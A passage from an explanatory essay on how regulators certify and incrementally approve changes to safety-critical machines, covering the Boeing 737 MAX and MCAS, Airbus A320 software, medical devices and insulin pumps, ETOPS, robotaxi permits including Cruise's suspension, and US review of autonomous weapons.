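As with the seL4 kernel, the size of the edit is a poor guide to how much evidence it affects. Evidence can also become invalid without any edit, because parts wear out and surroundings change. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a machine carry a model of its components and a model of the limits assumed at certification, and compare the two as it runs. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the machine could stop relying on it and alert an operator. The machine would not recertify itself, and it could detect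 only the departures that its models describe.

### The changed-product rule

An aircraft manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The authority must then decide whether the modified aircraft has to meet current safety rules or only the older rules that the approved design met.

Under the FAA's changed-product rule, issued in 2000, a significant change to an aircraft must meet current rules. A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Even then, the applicant can ask to keep the older rules for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer ones would add little safety or be impractical.

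*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows how this worked for the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous 737, and in July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change. Boeing then sought exceptions. One concerned a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults in the cockpit and helps pilots prioritize them. In an internal presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and noted that the system would also require more pilot training. The FAA granted the exception.

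The rudder cable on the 737 MAX is another example. In 1997 the FAA accepted the cable's position on an earlier 737, even though fragments from a bursting engine could cut it, but warned Boeing that new engines would require another review. When the MAX was given new engines, at least 18 FAA officials, most of them technical experts, concluded that the cable's position no longer met the rules, but FAA managers overruled them.

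### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The control column also became easier to pull in these manoeuvres, which the FAA's handling rules don't allow. Boeing tried adding small vanes to the wings, then turned to software.

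The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, MCAS acted only when speed, angle of attack and g-force were all high, a combination airline pilots would hardly ever meet. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

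In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can stall slowly without unusual g-force, so MCAS no longer required high g-force to activate. A single false reading of the angle of attack was now enough to trigger it. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back and the false reading continued, MCAS would push the nose down again a few seconds later.

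The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing assumed pilots would counter an unwanted activation, and the resulting hazard rating didn't require a second sensor. Its analysts assumed a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten, with a result that Boeing's records described as catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing employee doing certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

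Boeing also had reasons to avoid calling MCAS new. At a meeting in 2013, employees noted that calling it new might increase the certification work and pilot training required, and agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the older 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

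Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 in much the same way, killing 157.

### What the inquiries found and what changed

Aviation authorities from nine countries and the European Union examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, which worked for separate changes but didn't adequately cover cumulative effects, interactions between systems or crew responses. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019), they also found that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA, and that Boeing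 had not sufficiently examined the assumptions it carried over from the older 737.

Information about MCAS was spread across two certification plans and several groups of FAA staff. Boeing says it told regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff observed this in test flights. But the international reviewers found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to reflect this change. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. None of the 88 papers the FAA and Boeing wrote on particular features of the aircraft was about MCAS.

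A bad angle-of-attack reading also produced false stall warnings and wrong speed and altitude displays, which added to the crew's workload. In *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, US accident investigators concluded that Boeing's hazard assessment didn't adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation disagreed that the amended certificate was to blame. It asked a range of experts whether applying for a new certificate would have led to more scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and they said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have needed modern crew alerts. The experts are probably right that a new certificate wouldn't have exposed MCAS if the FAA had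 still received the same scattered information about it. The engineer has the better case on alerts, though nobody can show that modern alerts would have saved either flight. The committee did agree that regulators should consider the combined effect of many changes.

After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed MCAS and drafted a report that found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the regulations. If that was correct, the regulations allowed a large change to be certified despite those gaps.

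The FAA first responded in 2018 by ordering changes to the flight manual. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. FAA (2022) describes further changes, including a monitor that compares the stabiliser commands from the two flight computers. Pilots must also train in a simulator.

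In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before it delegates the job of approving it. The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX family.

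### A software version withdrawn from the A320

A change can also weaken a protection that worked before. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without command while the autopilot was on. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight controls. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*, the worst case would be an elevator movement that exceeds the aircraft's structural limits.

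EASA (2026) traces the weakness to a software update in one of the aircraft's computers. Software can determine whether a value corrupted by radiation reaches the elevators, so an analysis that treated radiation tolerance purely as a property of the hardware would have kept evidence that the update had invalidated. Airbus's analysis before the update may have been more careful, but it missed the problem.

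The withdrawal went much better. EASA issued an emergency order on 28 November, and ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that airlines had until 30 November to install a safe version of the computer. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the remedy for newer aircraft was essentially to reverse the recent update, which took a few hours at most. Older aircraft needed different hardware. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported soon afterwards that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work. Airlines could act quickly because they knew which version each aircraft carried and an approved older version existed.

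### Software updates on cars

United Nations Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires similar preparation from carmakers in Europe and other places that apply it. The manufacturer must have a software update management system. An authority inspects this system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles it suits and which other systems depend on the changed software, and determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may have to extend the approval. An identification number shows which approved software the vehicle carries.

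The regulation also requires that the car have enough battery power to finish installing an update, and that it return to its previous version or go into a safe state if the update fails. But the authority mostly approves the manufacturer's process and doesn't examine every update. A carmaker that wrongly decides an update has no effect on the approval may never submit it, so approval relies on the manufacturer's own change-impact analysis, as the certification of MCAS did.

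### Substantial equivalence

In the United States, the maker of a new medium-risk medical device usually compares it with a "predicate", an older device legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Bench tests are often enough to show this, without a clinical trial.

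The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, so the chain of comparisons can grow long. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one hip replacement back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those devices had already left the market because of high failure rates. The manufacturer, DePuy, had combined features of several earlier devices and did not have to test the combination in patients before selling it. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years.

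Software can follow the same route. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI-based devices they studied had reached the market through comparison with devices that didn't use AI. The comparison can be reasonable if the maker measures how well both devices do the same job, but it is less reassuring if the new device fails in ways the old one could not.

### Automated insulin delivery

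People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to take it, often through a pump. Too little insulin lets their blood glucose rise, which does harm over hours or years. Too much can cause a seizure, coma or death, sometimes during sleep. Developers automated this treatment one function at a time over about ten years, starting with the least risky one.

The first function, in Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, only switched insulin off. The FDA approved this pump in September 2013. It stopped insulin for up to two hours when a sensor under the skin measured low glucose. In a three-month trial, researchers randomly assigned 247 people to use a pump and sensor with or without this feature. Those with it had about 38% less low glucose at night, measured by depth and duration together, and their average glucose did not get worse. Later pumps stopped insulin earlier, when they predicted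 low glucose.

The next step was to let the software raise the dose as well as lower it. In September 2016 the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, the first "hybrid closed loop", which adjusted background insulin every five minutes while the user still entered meals. In the main trial, 124 people used it for three months after a two-week baseline. The share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 72%, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention that people get in a trial. The safety evidence was also limited, because 12,389 patient-days without a severe episode are compatible, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to nine a year per 100 users.

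Automatic correction doses came third. Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in December 2019, could give an extra dose up to once an hour if it predicted high glucose. It had stronger evidence, from a six-month trial that randomly assigned two-thirds of its 168 participants to use the system. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% for Control-IQ users and stayed at 59% for those with an ordinary pump and sensor, a gain of about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a fault in the tubing.

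### Separate approvals for sensor, pump and controller

The FDA had approved the 670G as a single product, so a better sensor would have required reopening the whole system's approval. In 2018 and 2019 the agency created separate device classes for sensors, pumps and controllers that are meant to work together. Each class has its own requirements, which serve as contracts between the parts. For example, a sensor's maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. A pump must deliver doses accurately, communicate securely and enter a safe state if it loses contact with the controller. Tandem could then add support for newer sensors without repeating the original Control-IQ trial for each one.

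Recalls show that this arrangement is weak where the automation depends on the pump's hardware. In 2020 the FDA gave its most serious classification to a recall of more than 322,000 Medtronic insulin pumps, including the 670G, because their plastic rings could break and cause the wrong dose. Medtronic had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death, although investigators could not attribute every injury to the ring. The automation was not at fault, but it needed an intact ring to deliver the correct dose.

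In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the repeated wireless contact drained the pump's battery until insulin delivery stopped. Tandem had reports of 224 injuries. An analyst who checked only whether the update changed the dosing would have missed this hazard, because the app affected the pump by draining its battery. In late 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, and reported seven deaths that might be connected. Even a controller that met all its own requirements would respond to such readings by withholding insulin that the user needed.

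Even so, insulin automation is a much better example of incremental approval than the 737 MAX. When a function gained more authority, its developers tested the whole system in people again. Boeing gave MCAS four times the authority but kept an argument about pilots it had made for the weaker version. The insulin developers also had easier conditions. Glucose changes over minutes, users can check it with a finger-prick test, and a few hundred volunteers can produce useful evidence within months.

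### Approving future updates in advance

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts in a predetermined change control plan. The first describes each planned modification, such as retraining an image reader on pictures from a new scanner. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve before release. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. If the retrained model misses its target, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

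A plan can authorise only specific, testable changes, and these generally have to keep the device within its intended use. Collecting more images, for example, would not allow the maker of a program approved to find eye disease in adults to start using it to diagnose children. The law also limits drift by requiring a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one that the manufacturer later changed under the plan.

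One early example is Caption Guidance, authorised in February 2020, which helps nurses take ultrasound images of the heart. Plans are still uncommon among the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices the FDA had listed by mid-2025. A plan's value also depends on its tests. If the test images come from the same few hospitals every year, each version can pass while the model gets worse at other hospitals.

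Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. They linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often. This doesn't prove that trials would have prevented the recalls, since widely used products from large companies also attract more reports. But the early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

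### How small changes add up

A reviewer who examines 201 changes one at a time makes 201 decisions, but those changes form 201 × 200 ÷ 2 = 20,100 pairs, before counting groups of three. Most pairs don't interact, and somebody has to find those that do. On the MAX, the engines changed the handling, the handling led to MCAS, and MCAS made a sensor critical that had mattered much less before. A specialist in any one of these areas could have reviewed the change and seen no reason to object.

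Comparing each version only with the last one also lets performance drift. Suppose a regulator accepts a new device if it performs at least 97% as well as its predecessor. After 20 generations that each just meet this limit, the newest device would perform about 54% as well as the original (0.97²⁰), a loss the regulator would have rejected in a single step. Safety margins can disappear in the same way if every new function uses a little more of a processor's spare time or an operator's attention.

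Manufacturers have an incentive to present each change as small when a large change requires more tests and training. Weapons developers could have the same incentive if the way they classify a modification determines whether it needs a new legal review. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring each new version to be compared with a fixed earlier version as well as the latest one, and by adding up changes until the total triggers a review of the whole machine. Such a review would cancel much of the saving from incremental approval, so regulators have to decide how often to require one. A sensible minimum would be to require it whenever a function gains authority over something that can kill, even if only one number in the code changes.

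## Widening and withdrawing permission to operate

A regulator can also widen a machine's permitted use in steps without any change to the machine. It allows a narrow use, monitors the results, and allows a wider use once they meet a threshold it stated in advance. If the results get worse, it restricts the machine to the narrower use again. Twin-engine airliners are the best-documented example.

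### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails, the other has to carry it to an airport. American rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured in still air at the speed they fly on one engine. Flights beyond that limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) traces how the limit grew. The agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 to open routes to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. The 2007 rule made longer diversions possible.

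The threshold limits the rate at which engines shut down in flight. If each of the two engines shuts down *r* times per flight hour, the aircraft has 2*r* shutdowns per flight hour, and the chance that the other engine also shuts down during a diversion of *d* hours is *r* × *d*. The aircraft therefore loses both engines 2*r*²*d* times per flight hour. The required rates below come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* design requirements, and the last column applies this formula to them.

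| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes (any limit beyond 180 has the same threshold) | 0.01 | 1.1 |

A manufacturer that qualifies for 120 minutes with a rate above 0.02 must also list corrections that would lower it to 0.02. The formula overstates the risk by assuming that the aircraft is at the farthest point for the whole flight. It could also badly understate the risk, because it assumes that the engines fail independently and that the remaining engine is no more likely to fail under a heavier load.

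Before 1985 the FAA considered a shutdown rate of 0.02 the best the industry could achieve. Rates then fell to 0.01 or lower, which Defense Daily equates to one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights. The FAA credits better designs and the aggressive maintenance that manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets within the limits. Besides providing a way to measure the engines, the threshold apparently gave manufacturers a reason to improve them.

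Regulators could gather this evidence without exposing many passengers to the risk they were assessing. They count engine shutdowns on every aircraft of the type, including those that never cross an ocean, because a shutdown over Kansas is as informative as one over the Atlantic. An applicant normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service, which would include about five shutdowns at the 0.02 rate. Single shutdowns are therefore frequent enough to count, whereas the loss of both engines is far too rare.

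The airline needs its own approval. It normally flies an aircraft and engine combination for a year before being approved for diversions of up to 120 minutes, then spends another year at that level before getting 180. Under "early ETOPS", which the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777, the manufacturer can get its approval before the new aircraft has a service record. Instead, it must show that the new design has corrected relevant problems from its earlier aircraft, fly maximum-length diversions on one engine, and track every fault it finds.

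Other equipment has to last through the diversion too. The cargo hold's fire suppression system, for instance, must work for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. Shutdown rates are also a poor measure of the risk that one cause will stop both engines. In August 2001 a twin had to land without power on an island in the eastern Atlantic because its crew didn't know that fuel was leaking overboard. The 2007 rule added an alert that goes off while the crew still has enough fuel to divert.

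Reducing or withdrawing permission takes judgement, because shutdown rates in small fleets are erratic. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single engine shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01 for the longest diversions. Even if the engines' underlying rate were exactly at that limit, the fleet would have about a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. The FAA therefore doesn't revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. It requires an investigation, and may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval if it finds a systemic problem.

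In April 2018 the FAA cut the extended-operations limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Rolls-Royce had warned that if one engine failed, prolonged high thrust might make the other fail before the aircraft reached an airport. The simple formula assumes that one engine's failure does not make the other more likely to fail. An official notice, *CAN 2018-05* (2018), put the affected fleet at about 262 aircraft worldwide and recorded that EASA let engines with new or refurbished blades keep unrestricted approval for their first 300 flight cycles. Because approval comes in steps, regulators could lower the limit instead of grounding the aircraft, which could still fly routes closer to airports.

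### Automatic landing

Automatic landing went through similar steps, each permitting worse visibility. In Category I, the crew must see the runway or its lights by 200 feet above the ground or abandon the landing. Category II lowers that decision height to 100 feet. The FAA defined Category IIIa as having a decision height below 100 feet, or none, and visibility along the runway of at least 700 feet. Category IIIb permits even lower visibility.

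*The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) describes the stage at which British European Airways' Trident airliners could land automatically in Category II weather, in which the captain saw the runway from a height of at least 100 feet and could monitor the rest of the landing. Meanwhile, the airline used flight recorder data to work towards Category III.

Recording where an aircraft touches down on each landing provides more information than counting successful landings. Suppose the touchdown points have a standard deviation of 100 metres, and the tarmac begins 500 metres before the average touchdown point. If the points follow a normal distribution, the aircraft will land short about once in 3.5 million landings. A few hundred recorded landings are enough to estimate the standard deviation, but not to show whether the distribution is still normal that far from the average.

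The required equipment changes as the pilot becomes less able to help. A "fail-passive" system disconnects after a fault without destabilizing the aircraft, so the pilot must be able to take over or climb away. A "fail-operational" system completes the landing despite a fault. A crew that loses equipment required for one landing category must use the limits of a less demanding category, so permission can narrow during a flight.

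Landings in clear weather are good evidence about landings in fog because the aircraft follows radio signals, which fog barely affects. Fog does obscure a camera's view, so for a car that steers by camera, driving in clear weather is not such good evidence about driving in fog.

### California's permits and the UN rules

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules set out in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Manufacturers must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the state had previously barred. They must also submit a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Robotaxi companies face separate requirements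 from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Meeting the mileage threshold is evidence of experience more than of safety. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had roughly 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with three times that rate would average only 0.57 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, and would have a 57% chance of having none. Most of the argument for moving up therefore has to come from the safety case.

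The DMV now also collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Like engine shutdowns, these events happen often enough to count, but their connection with serious crashes is less direct. The European Commission tested warning signs of this kind on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks regulations. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This result doesn't yet show that a fleet with fewer close approaches will kill fewer people.

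United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in January 2021 for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. An amendment that took effect two years later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 148 metres from 130 km/h. The higher limit therefore needed new evidence about sensor range, which a clean record in traffic jams couldn't provide.

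In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these cars must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and monitor performance after sale. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these processes than on pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

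UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the type-approval version, Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Details also remain unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out requirements in the text that have no matching provision for assessing them, and Japan wants to discuss cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions.

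A parallel technical regulation lets countries adopt the same requirements through self-certification, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains. The United States supported the UN's work, but its federal government is currently working on voluntary guidance. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating that guidance, and it will take comments until July 2027. For now, the states decide whether a driverless service may operate.

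### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reached the last stage of California's permit process when the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Engineers later found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over.

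Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but didn't mention it. The DMV said it saw video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers hired by the company concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, and had let it "speak for itself". Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA.

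On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation. It left the permit for testing with safety drivers in place. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

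The software fault might have justified a temporary restriction and a repair. The omission was worse for the permit system, because a regulator can't tell whether a company's other results meet the threshold if it can't trust the company's reports. The suspension worked, but it came three weeks after the crash, and the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. California's 2026 rules make intermediate steps easier by letting the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather.

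### Reporting, investigation and the power to suspend

Aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents, so that hazards can be found before they kill people. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

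The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA's role matters because few pilots would confess to the agency that can take away their licence. The reports can't reliably show how often events happen, since nobody knows how many go unreported.

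American arrangements differ considerably between the three sectors:

| | Airliners | Driverless cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Accidents, serious incidents and many equipment failures | Crashes, to NHTSA; further data, to California | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions |
| Confidential reports | National system run by NASA | No comparable national system | Hospitals can report to protected patient-safety organisations |
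| Independent investigation | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents | NTSB investigates selected crashes | No comparable permanent body |
| Power to stop use | FAA can ground aircraft or narrow their use | NHTSA can order recalls; California can suspend permits | FDA can order recalls or withdraw approval |

Aviation has the strongest system of investigation, partly because the NTSB neither certifies aircraft nor regulates airlines, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions. The FDA depends heavily on medical device manufacturers to investigate their own products, and doctors may not recognise that a device contributed to the death of a patient who was already ill. Robotaxi companies usually hold the best evidence about their crashes, and the Cruise case showed that a legal duty to report a crash doesn't ensure a complete account.

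### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose making such revisions the basis of certification in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*. The certificate would list which uses are permitted in which contexts, such as delivering parcels in suburbs with a strong radio signal, and regulators and designers would revise the list as they learned more. They model this on drug approval, in which the FDA first permits limited use under close supervision and broadens it as evidence accumulates.

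The proposal has three stages. In early-phase testing, engineers check the software in a laboratory and build a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. In transitional testing, they operate the machine in the real world under tight control and seek out difficult situations to find where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the machine works within its permitted pairs while people gradually relax their monitoring. A surprise at any stage can send the machine back to an earlier one, and can lead to a new design as well as a narrower permission.

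The worked example is a delivery drone that lands wherever it is when it loses its radio link, possibly on top of a delivery robot. Let *p*₁ be the chance of losing the link and *p*₂ the chance of regaining it. If designers assume that the two are equal, the drone's chance of completing its mission safely is at least about 93% in the model. If field tests then show that the two differ, the designers recalculate, and might permit the drone to operate only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. A city with thick concrete walls could exceed that limit. The company could fit a better radio, add signal towers, or let the drone land on rooftops, away from the robot. In the model, rooftop landings make the mission safe whatever the two probabilities are, but cause long waits.

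The calculation depends on a grid with one drone and one robot, but a real street contains hazards that no designer put in the model. Bakirtzis and colleagues treat the model as partial evidence and rely on testing to correct it. They don't settle how much evidence should justify each wider permission. A regulator would have to decide that before the company had an interest in a particular answer.

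A more basic objection is that the public bears the risk while developers and regulators learn. People in a drug trial hear about the risks, agree to take part and can leave. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged had not agreed to take part and was not a Cruise customer.

Defenders of incremental certification can reply that some faults will inevitably be found only in public use. Boeing's 737 MAX had a conventional certificate, and airlines still discovered its fault in passenger service. Staging at least limits the harm. If a robotaxi is three times as dangerous as human drivers and nobody knows it, it will cause about 0.4 extra injury crashes in 50,000 miles of testing, but about 380 if a large fleet drives 50 million miles at the start. Keeping a robotaxi that is safer than human drivers off the road would also lead to avoidable deaths.

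This is a good argument for small early stages, but bystanders still haven't consented. Regulators could come closer to the medical model by having people independent of the company approve each stage, telling residents about it, guaranteeing compensation and deciding in advance which results would stop it. The case for exposing bystanders is also weaker when developers could learn the same thing on a closed track or with a safety driver who can intervene.

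## How armed autonomous systems are approved today

The United States publishes detailed rules for approving autonomous weapons but very little about how it applies them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that circles over a marked area for up to an hour, searches for mobile missile launchers and dives into any it recognises. An operator can call off an attack but doesn't choose the launcher. Because "any missile launcher" is a type of target rather than a specific group, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 classes the drone as an autonomous weapon system.

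### The first senior review

The company can build and fly prototypes before any senior official has to approve the weapon. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 directive, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon and doesn't cover early research, including field experiments.

The first review comes before formal development, which in smaller programmes starts after the preliminary design review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area or, if it can't, will break off or request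 an operator's input. For the drone, they would ask what happens if the hour runs out mid-dive or wind carries it over the boundary.

The design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a congressional analyst who explains that this doesn't require manual control. A person can assess an area and decide to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Pentagon claimed, in a statement reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, as its definition of an autonomous weapon shows.

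### Testing, safety and law

In developmental testing, engineers check the drone against its specification, for example on a range with real launchers, decoys and ordinary lorries. The directive requires them to look for unanticipated behaviour, repeatedly test the drone's resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that its algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. Aviation regulators prefer frozen models, but an armed drone may need retraining at short notice because an enemy can repaint its launchers in a day. If engineers can retrain it in a week, testers need to be able to recheck it in about the same time.

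A weapons-safety board, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, then examines the danger to the drone's own side. Its members review the hazard analysis, which uses the severity categories of *MIL-STD-882E*, and ask whether the weapon could explode in storage or arm too early. Under the military's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, a fuze needs at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical effects, such as acceleration and airflow, so that dropping a crate can't arm the warhead. The chance that the fuze's safety system fails before the arming sequence begins must be less than one in a million.

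The directive sets no comparable number for attacks on the wrong target, even though target selection is the function most likely to kill the wrong people. It instead sets the vaguer standard of "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements while the weapon still meets its mission. One reason is that engineers can test a fuze thousands of times against known forces, but the drone's rate of mistaken attacks depends on how many lorries in the area look like launchers.

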